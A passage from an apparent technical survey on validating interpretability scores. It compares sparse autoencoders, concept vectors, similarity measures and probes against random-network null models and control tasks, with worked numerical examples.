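A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and only a few features are active at a time.

An SAE tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction d and adds up the results:

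x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant vector

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constant is zero. The dictionary can rebuild the activation (3.1, 3.9) closely as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with one active feature instead of two. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to rebuild activations accurately from few active features. Real dictionaries often have 16 to 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

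### Four common scores

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the squared error averages 2 and the squared distance averages 10, the explained variance is 0.8.

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain another. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and asked it for a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of the model then read 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and used the description to predict which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

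This score is still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) reported 0.866 for the neurons of a new architecture, compared with 0.667 for a conventional one of the same width. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an early reason for caution about judging features by their top examples. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

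Sparse probing tests whether one or a few features can represent a known concept, such as a person's profession. The researcher picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on only those features.

Causal editing tests whether changing a model's features can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher takes the sentence "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The RAVEL benchmark, which Korznikov and colleagues used, averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would preserve all the other facts but never change the target, so it should score about 0.5.

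### SAEs for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, appeared at ICLR in 2026.

| Version | Weights inside the model | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's random starting values | Pythia's random starting values |
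| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B described each feature, then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature fires. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

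In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained model, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Explained variance followed a broadly similar pattern, and the random versions were usually closer to the trained model than to the control.

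Another standard score measures how much worse a language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. This score is uninformative for a random model, which predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

The two re-randomised versions, which keep the overall scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the total size of the feature activations. A researcher who used only step 0 as the null model might therefore mistake a difference in scale for a sign of learning.

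The overlap remained when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. They also tried a very small dictionary for Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately, but its interpretability scores were similar. So this score was insensitive to both the dictionary's quality and the model's training.

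These models all come from one family. The sample of 100 features is also tiny compared with the largest dictionaries, which contain more than 250,000. If 1% of a trained model's features were sophisticated, the sample would contain about one, and the average would hardly change.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, even where the scores overlapped. As a rough measure of abstractness, they took the texts that activate a feature most and calculated the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The token entropy is

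−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way. Sample features from the random models fired on single words such as "papers", "trainers" and "tasks", whereas a feature from the eighth layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

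The descriptions alone would not have revealed this difference. Llama described one feature of a random model as being about people or entities with authority over something, but the feature fired on "Stark" in each of its top three texts, which mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

Entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads across tokens, which isn't the same as how abstract the feature is. The control had consistently high entropy, although its features made no sense. A feature that fired on "bank" only in texts about rivers would have an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context. Entropy is more useful when combined with the interpretability score. In the random models, features with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched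 their descriptions.

### Why random layers leave something to find

Language is sparse before a model processes it. Each position in a text holds one token from a large vocabulary, and most concepts come up rarely. An untrained model still gives every token a fixed embedding, which the residual stream carries forward.

Heap and colleagues show with a toy model that a random layer can preserve this kind of structure. Let z be a sparse list of feature values and let the columns of D be the features' directions, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

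Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not. For example, take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with only the third active at a value of 5. Then x = (5, 5). The matrix

W = [2 1; −1 1]

turns the directions into (2, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), and turns x into (15, 0), which is 5 × (3, 0). A single feature still explains the activation, and a new SAE could learn its new direction.

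This argument covers only linear layers, so Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer network with a ReLU. They gave it artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared this with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. An SAE needed far less total activation to rebuild the sparse data than the noise. This gap was much smaller after both had passed through the network, so random layers may also create sparse structure that wasn't in the input. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in transformers.

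The control is consistent with this explanation, since scores fell to near chance when tokens no longer had fixed embeddings. But feeding noise to a trained model also disrupts everything else it computes, so the control doesn't isolate the cause.

The scores on random models could also be accurate. A random network still computes something, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe that simple computation faithfully. "Fires on the word 'papers'" can be a true and useful description of a feature, but it is not evidence that the model learned the feature.

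### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

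In their summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline did this well on all three measures. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

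| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs is therefore an overstatement, although many of the gaps are small.

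An edit that does nothing is expected to score 0.5. The fully trained SAE's editing score is 0.22 above this level, and the frozen decoder's is only 0.054 above it. In the Llama model, one frozen-decoder SAE had evidently failed to learn, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The test could hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one at that layer or at the later Gemma layer.

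### What the frozen SAEs still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so the good probing score shows that features can track a concept even if their decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

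A soft-frozen direction can also learn more than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the SAE can reach

0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with f, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. That rules out a close match with f but not partial alignment.

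Their own results suggest that partial alignment matters. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. It was 0.562 when the same kind of random starting directions were kept fixed. A small learned component therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over fixed random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because ordinary SAEs behave similarly. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions had barely moved. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) also found that the directions of an SAE for Pythia-160M ended up close to where they started, with a matched cosine of 0.895. But it argues that direction is a poor way to identify a feature, and instead tracks features by the inputs that activate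 them.

Replacing part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with random weights can raise its score. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features with a measurable estimated effect on a model's output. The count was 328 for the trained SAE and 225 with a random decoder, but it rose to 3,040 with a random encoder because that encoder activated nearly all of the roughly 16,000 features. A fair comparison has to keep the number of active features similar.

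### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reached explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

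Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so the low recovery percentages are less serious than they seem. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Even so, the three weaker designs must have explained part of the variance with directions that do not correspond to true features.

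The failures in a second test, where all the features were equally common, are harder to excuse. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, although its explained variance was about 0.67. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike features in real text.

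### Two null models and two conclusions

Both studies compare a trained system with a random one, but they randomise different parts. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Their results show that a high score is weak evidence that the language model learned the feature, since the feature may come from the text itself. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised the SAE. Their results show that a high score is also weak evidence that the SAE found the directions the model uses.

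An SAE could recover the structure of a random network perfectly, or describe a well-trained network with arbitrary directions, so neither conclusion implies the other. New scores should therefore be checked with both kinds of test.

Both results also depend on the details of the experiment, whereas the collapse of TCAV before a linear output layer follows from the architecture alone. A different model, layer or describing model could widen the gap. Like SAEs, linear probes can do well on untrained networks.

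### Scores that do separate trained and random models

Board games provide the clearest contrary evidence. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The lists never show the board, but a researcher can work out from them whether, say, a knight is on f3.

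Their coverage score is the F1 score of the feature that best detects each such fact, averaged across facts. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. Their reconstruction score measures how well the most precise features predict the whole board in new games.

| Score | SAE on a random model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
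| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random model's chess coverage is close to what a useless feature would get. A board has at most 32 pieces, and there are 768 possible combinations of piece and square, so at most about 4% of these combinations are present at any time. A feature that was always on would score at most 0.08 on average.

Heap and colleagues reply that board games are very different from language, where rare words often correspond to meaningful concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The scores also differ, because automated interpretability allows any pattern that a language model can describe, including a single word, whereas Karvonen and colleagues chose the facts in advance. Most of these facts depend on several moves, so features that respond to single tokens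 can't capture them.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in small groups of raw activation dimensions, without an SAE. Trained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and random ones scored 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes what remained in the random models to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers, much as the toy model suggests.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) instead replaced a trained SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and tested both on matching related items in knowledge graphs, program code and formal mathematics. The random encoder did much worse, though uneven sparsity may explain part of the gap. Both encoders activated about 125 features per input on average, but the random one typically activated only 50, and 11% of its features never fired in the sample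 used to set its threshold.

### Replies from SAE researchers

In a forum thread from early 2025, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accepted the result of Heap and colleagues but attributed it to the scoring method. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe automatically, because "fires on this token" is a simple rule. Another predicted that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection.

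The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, which included a version with random weights. In the random version, the researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. Automated scores distinguished the trained model from the random one, which fits with the larger gap Heap and colleagues found in small models.

In May 2026, the SAE researcher Chanin published a fuller response, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE scores. Chanin described the audit as complementary to the work of Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. Two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on probing with one feature, before the difference was reliable. By this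 standard, interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are reliably different, while the difference between probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. SAEs that matched the true features better generally did better on sparse probing, so sparse probing does measure quality to some extent. But scores reach their ceiling early. With 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single features, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may be one reason crude baselines can score almost as well as full SAEs.

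Two other scores in the collection, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did worse. Both measure what happens to a classifier when the researcher deletes certain features, and both could fall as an SAE's training went on. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary even scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both scores and using a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The test could not include automated interpretability, because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe in words.

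## What the cases share and how they differ

All seven cases except the SAE results have a proof that covers at least an idealised version of the problem.

| Score | Condition on the architecture or data | What it reduces to | Sense of "trivial" | Proved or observed | What information survives | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A linear output layer comes next | The sign of w · v | Input-independent | Proved | Whether the class weights and the concept vector point to the same side | Use a layer with a nonlinearity after it |
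| Total of gradient times input | ReLU layers without constants, or LayerNorm | The output, or zero | Training-independent (the rule holds for any weights) | Proved | The individual scores | Freeze LayerNorm's scale |
| z⁺ heat maps and attention rollout | Many layers | One map shared by all classes or tokens | Training-independent for the later layers (z⁺); the same for every class (rollout) | Proved in the limit, observed in real networks | The early layers and the image, or the effect of position | Pass back negative relevance, or measure attention's real share |
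| CCA and CKA | Layers about as wide as the number of inputs, or wider | A constant (CCA) or a baseline that rises with width (CKA) | Training-independent | Proved | Shared nearest neighbours | Add inputs, remove the bias or shuffle |
| Right angles between concept directions | Whitened vectors in many dimensions | The overlap between word lists | Equally good for any concept | Proved for small vocabularies, approximate for real ones | Directions that predict held-out words | Compare held-out words with shuffled vectors |
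| Accuracy of a causal abstraction | An unrestricted alignment map | 100% | Equally good for any algorithm | Proved, and observed on random networks | How well simple maps fit new inputs | Restrict the map and try other interventions |
| SAE interpretability and reconstruction | Text with sparse structure | Unknown | Nearly training-independent | Observed | Token entropy and facts chosen in advance | Randomise the model and the dictionary separately |

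The proofs differ in how closely they describe real networks. The TCAV theorem applies exactly to a standard ResNet, and the CCA theorem applies to any layer that is wide enough. The other proofs assume conditions that real systems only approximate, such as infinitely many layers or a map with unlimited flexibility.

### Five causes

TCAV's score collapses because the network's final step is linear. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so a score that uses the class images only to compute that gradient cannot depend on them.

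The total of gradient times input follows from a scaling symmetry. Bias terms break this symmetry, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) restores it by treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

The z⁺ rule and attention rollout both multiply many non-negative matrices. Each multiplication mixes the columns or rows of the product with positive weights, which makes them more similar. Sixt and colleagues expect the same failure in recurrent networks, because unrolling one over time gives a long chain of layers. Maps also converged under a common version of LRP that their theorem doesn't cover, which gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of −1. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* offers one explanation, which is that the maps from these methods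 align with the input. It applies the same explanation to guided backpropagation, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

Having more dimensions than data affects both CCA and the angles between concept directions, both of which involve whitening. Kornblith and colleagues show that one can build a score with CCA's invariance by first replacing each layer's activations with an orthonormal basis, which is a form of whitening. If there are at least as many dimensions as items, this step puts all the items at right angles and gives them equal lengths, so no differences between layers remain to compare. Scores that keep the variances degrade more gradually. One is Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one layer can be rotated onto another. Its correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it.

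Random networks can have perfect causal abstractions because the explanation is flexible enough to fit anything. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers, so researchers proposed limiting probes' capacity or penalising their complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about linear maps from brain recordings to a model's features. Geiger and colleagues report that some consider these maps too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive. Having more dimensions than data is arguably a special case of excess flexibility, because the matrix that makes two wide layers equivalent also has enough free parameters to fit any data.

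The SAE results are only partly explained. A random linear layer preserves sparse structure that is already in the text, and a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features has a lot of flexibility to fit it. Heap and colleagues also found that interpretability scores rose with model size in both random and trained models. They suspect that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to recognise from a description. But nobody can calculate from this what a random model should score, partly because the score depends on what another language model writes, so researchers have to measure the baseline.

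More data helps with some of these causes but not others. Adding inputs lowers CKA's baseline, and testing on new names exposed some of the flexible alignment maps. But more zebra photographs can't change a TCAV score computed just before a linear output layer, and with LayerNorm the scores would still add up to zero for every new prompt.

### Five checks before an experiment

A researcher can find many of these problems on paper.

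1. Substitute the architecture into the score's definition and simplify. Multiplications need particular care, because gradient times input counts a product twice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that this happens in the MLP layers of many language models even with the nonlinear part held fixed. DeepLIFT can also fail at multiplications, although its designers meant it to be complete. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2) the output is 4, but with a zero baseline each input scores 4, for a total of 8.

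2. List the transformations that leave the score unchanged. For similarity scores, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) provides a catalogue that includes reordering the units, shifting or rescaling the activations, and applying any invertible linear transformation. If one of these would change the answer to the researcher's question, the score is unsuitable. It is also worth checking the reverse, whether the score can change when the network's function does not.

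3. Count dimensions against samples, including the samples used to fit a concept vector. ResNet-50's pooling layer has 2,048 units. Aslam and colleagues used 200 pictures for each facial concept, and with 200 others for contrast there are 400 points. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 points perfectly, however one labels them. Accuracy on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the concept exists. Similarly, a linear regression from one layer to another fits perfectly once the predicting layer is as wide as the number of inputs.

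4. Compute the expected value for random weights or independent data, and how much it varies. It helps to choose a score whose baseline the researcher can keep constant across models, such as the nearest-neighbour score.

5. Ask whether an invented concept would score as well. The "bleggs" and "rubes" of Golechha and colleagues needed six imaginary tokens and no trained network.

The reverse check in step 2 can reveal a different kind of fault. For example, two hidden ReLU units might have activations of (1, 2) for one input and (2, 1) for another, which gives a cosine of 0.8 between the two vectors. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the activations to (10, 2) and (20, 1) and raises their cosine to 0.99.

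In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of weight changes that preserve a network's function affects its activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. These changes are enough to make the similarity tables of two networks with the same function almost uncorrelated. Two networks with different functions can also have highly correlated tables. Under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm removes this freedom, and each feature then counts according to its contribution to the function. Training may not find such weights, so a difference in similarity scores doesn't by itself show that two networks compute different things.

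### A worked example: the cosine between a concept and a class

Take a layer just before a linear output layer. The cosine between a concept vector v and a class's output weights w is

cos = (w · v) / (|w| × |v|)

where |w| is the length of w. The cosine has the same sign as the TCAV derivative, but it also shows how closely the two directions agree.

Neither w nor v depends on the class's images, so the cosine is input-independent by construction. Substituting the definition of v shows what it measures. With SignalCAV, v is a difference between two mean activations. The output layer is linear and its constant cancels, so

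w · v = average logit of the concept pictures − average logit of the random pictures

A positive cosine between "striped" and "zebra" therefore means that the striped pictures have a higher average zebra logit than the random ones. A researcher can check this from the logits, without a concept vector or photographs of zebras.

Rotating w and v together, or multiplying either by a positive number, leaves the cosine unchanged. But the cosine can change even when the network's output probabilities don't. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits for an image by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, with w₁ = (2, −1), w₂ = (1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between w₁ and v is 0.18. Subtracting w₂ from both classes' weights turns w₁ into (1, −1.5), and the cosine becomes −0.33. Subtracting the average of all the classes' weights first,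 or using the difference between two classes' weights, avoids this ambiguity.

To find the baseline, suppose that v is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. Because rotation doesn't matter, we can place w along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to v₁, the first entry of v. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The average of v₁ itself is zero. Its standard deviation is therefore

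1/√d

For d = 64, the standard deviation is 0.125, so a cosine of 0.1 is only 0.8 standard deviations from zero, and about 43% of random directions would be at least that far from zero. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so the same cosine is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and about one random direction in seven billion would be at least that far.

Even then, the agreement is slight. The squared cosine is the share of w's squared length that lies along v, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a share of 1%. For a random direction, the share would average 0.02% in 4,096 dimensions and 1.6% in 64.

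An invented concept is a stricter test than a random direction. If the "concept" pictures are an arbitrary set of photographs, v is the difference between two arbitrary averages, and it tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. The standard deviation of the cosine is then roughly

√(share of the activations' total variance that lies along w)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, the share of variance along w is 1/d and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d, as before. But a trained classifier's logits have to differ between images, so the share may well be larger. If it is 1%, the standard deviation is 0.1 even in 4,096 dimensions, and a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. A researcher can calculate the share by running the network on ordinary photographs and dividing the variance of the class's logit by |w|² times the total variance of the activations.

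## Testing a score against a null model

A short derivation gives a formula for the baseline of a cosine. Most interpretability scores have no such formula, so researchers estimate the baseline by computing the score on many null models. The statistics are simple, but the result depends heavily on the choice of null model, and comparing a network with random ones cannot reveal every fault.

### A test that works with 20 null models

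*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general version of the test. The researcher picks a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits. It might be a probe's accuracy on held-out data, or the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of real interventions. The researcher then builds B null models, runs the whole method on each of them, including any fitting or searching, and records T every time. The p-value is

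p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose B is 20 and a probe's real accuracy is 0.81. If all 20 null accuracies are lower, p = 1/21 = 0.048. If one of them reaches 0.81, p = 2/21 = 0.095. So with 20 null models, p is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the real accuracy is higher than every null accuracy.

The formula adds 1 to the top and bottom because the real network counts as one more draw. If it were no different from the null models, each of the 21 values would be equally likely to be the largest. Without the added 1s, a single null value of 0.81 or more would give p = 1/20 = 0.05, and the score would appear to pass, although it would rank at least that high by chance in 2 cases out of 21.

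The test is valid for any number of null models B, but a larger B gives finer p-values and more power to detect a real difference. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* used 999 randomisations, so its smallest possible p is 0.001. It left the neural network unchanged and randomised the reference map of which genes regulate which, keeping the number of links into and out of every gene.

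Testing many layers requires more null models. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and a layer needs at least 239 null models to reach it. Alternatively, the researcher can compare the best layer of the real network with the best layer of each null model, as in the calibration of similarity scores.

### What each null model tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null model and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each addresses a different question.

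| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The architecture and the inputs | Does training affect the score? |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The learned word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
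| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Does the score depend on particular units or directions? |
| The labels given to a probe, by shuffling | The trained network | Could the probe do this well if the labels had no link to the inputs? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Did the property appear later in training? |

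None of these null models requires training a new network if someone saved the earlier checkpoints. A random rotation or shuffled labels may take no more compute than one pass through the network. Training a whole network on shuffled labels, as in the melanoma audit, is a separate null model that takes more compute.

### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes on two language models. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The gap in accuracy between the trained model and the copies widened in the later layers, but it was not statistically significant at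 any layer.

The random copies still give every word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews.

Accuracy on part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, peaked in the middle layers of trained BERT. Every layer would look impressive compared with a rule that always guesses the most common tag, but only the middle layers stood out when compared with 100 random copies of the model, and by a much smaller margin.

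In the remaining experiment, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The statistic was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The researchers kept the learned embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. In the trained model's final layers, R² exceeded this null baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

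The researchers caution that a layer may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech even if it fails the test. The test measures only what the trained model adds, and much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. For contrast, they suggest using a target that no linear probe can read from the tokens, as was roughly the case for the positions of chess pieces in the board-game experiments.

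A score may also fail the test because there is too little data. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small contribution from training. The gap widens in BERT's later layers, which is a reason not to conclude that training added nothing about sentiment.

A score that beats the null model also needs careful interpretation. The random layers damaged the geographic information, so a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat them and still be worse than the embeddings. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. To support that conclusion, a trained layer would have to beat the embeddings' R² of 0.45 as well as the random layers.

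Readers also need to see the difference in R² itself, because the figure of 25 standard deviations doesn't measure how much geographic information the model encodes. If R² varied between the null models with a standard deviation of 0.003, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of just 0.075. The p-value is even less informative about the size of the difference, since with 100 null models it is 0.0099 for any score higher than all of theirs.

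### Control tasks for probes

Random networks provide a baseline for the activations, but high accuracy may also come from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so "run" might always have tag 17. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, words would have no consistent tags to memorise, and the test would not measure this ability.

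They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives percentages for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

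The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better at the real task and over 20 points better at memorising. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore reflect the probe more than ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Control tasks and random networks can lead to conflicting conclusions. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, which suggests that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang explain that the untrained network makes words easy to identify, and a word's identity is usually enough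 to predict its tag. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something else.

This is a reasonable explanation, but nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy was 75.7% for the untrained network and 65.2% for the second layer. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by discarding word identities. The untrained network's score of 20.6 also shows that a probe can be fairly selective when the layers it reads have learned nothing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but even if it does, the property may come from the word vectors.

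*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because the activations have to supply the identity of each word.

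Researchers now design control tasks around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into a run that answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so position no longer helps distinguish success from failure. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed the second kind of control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

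### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

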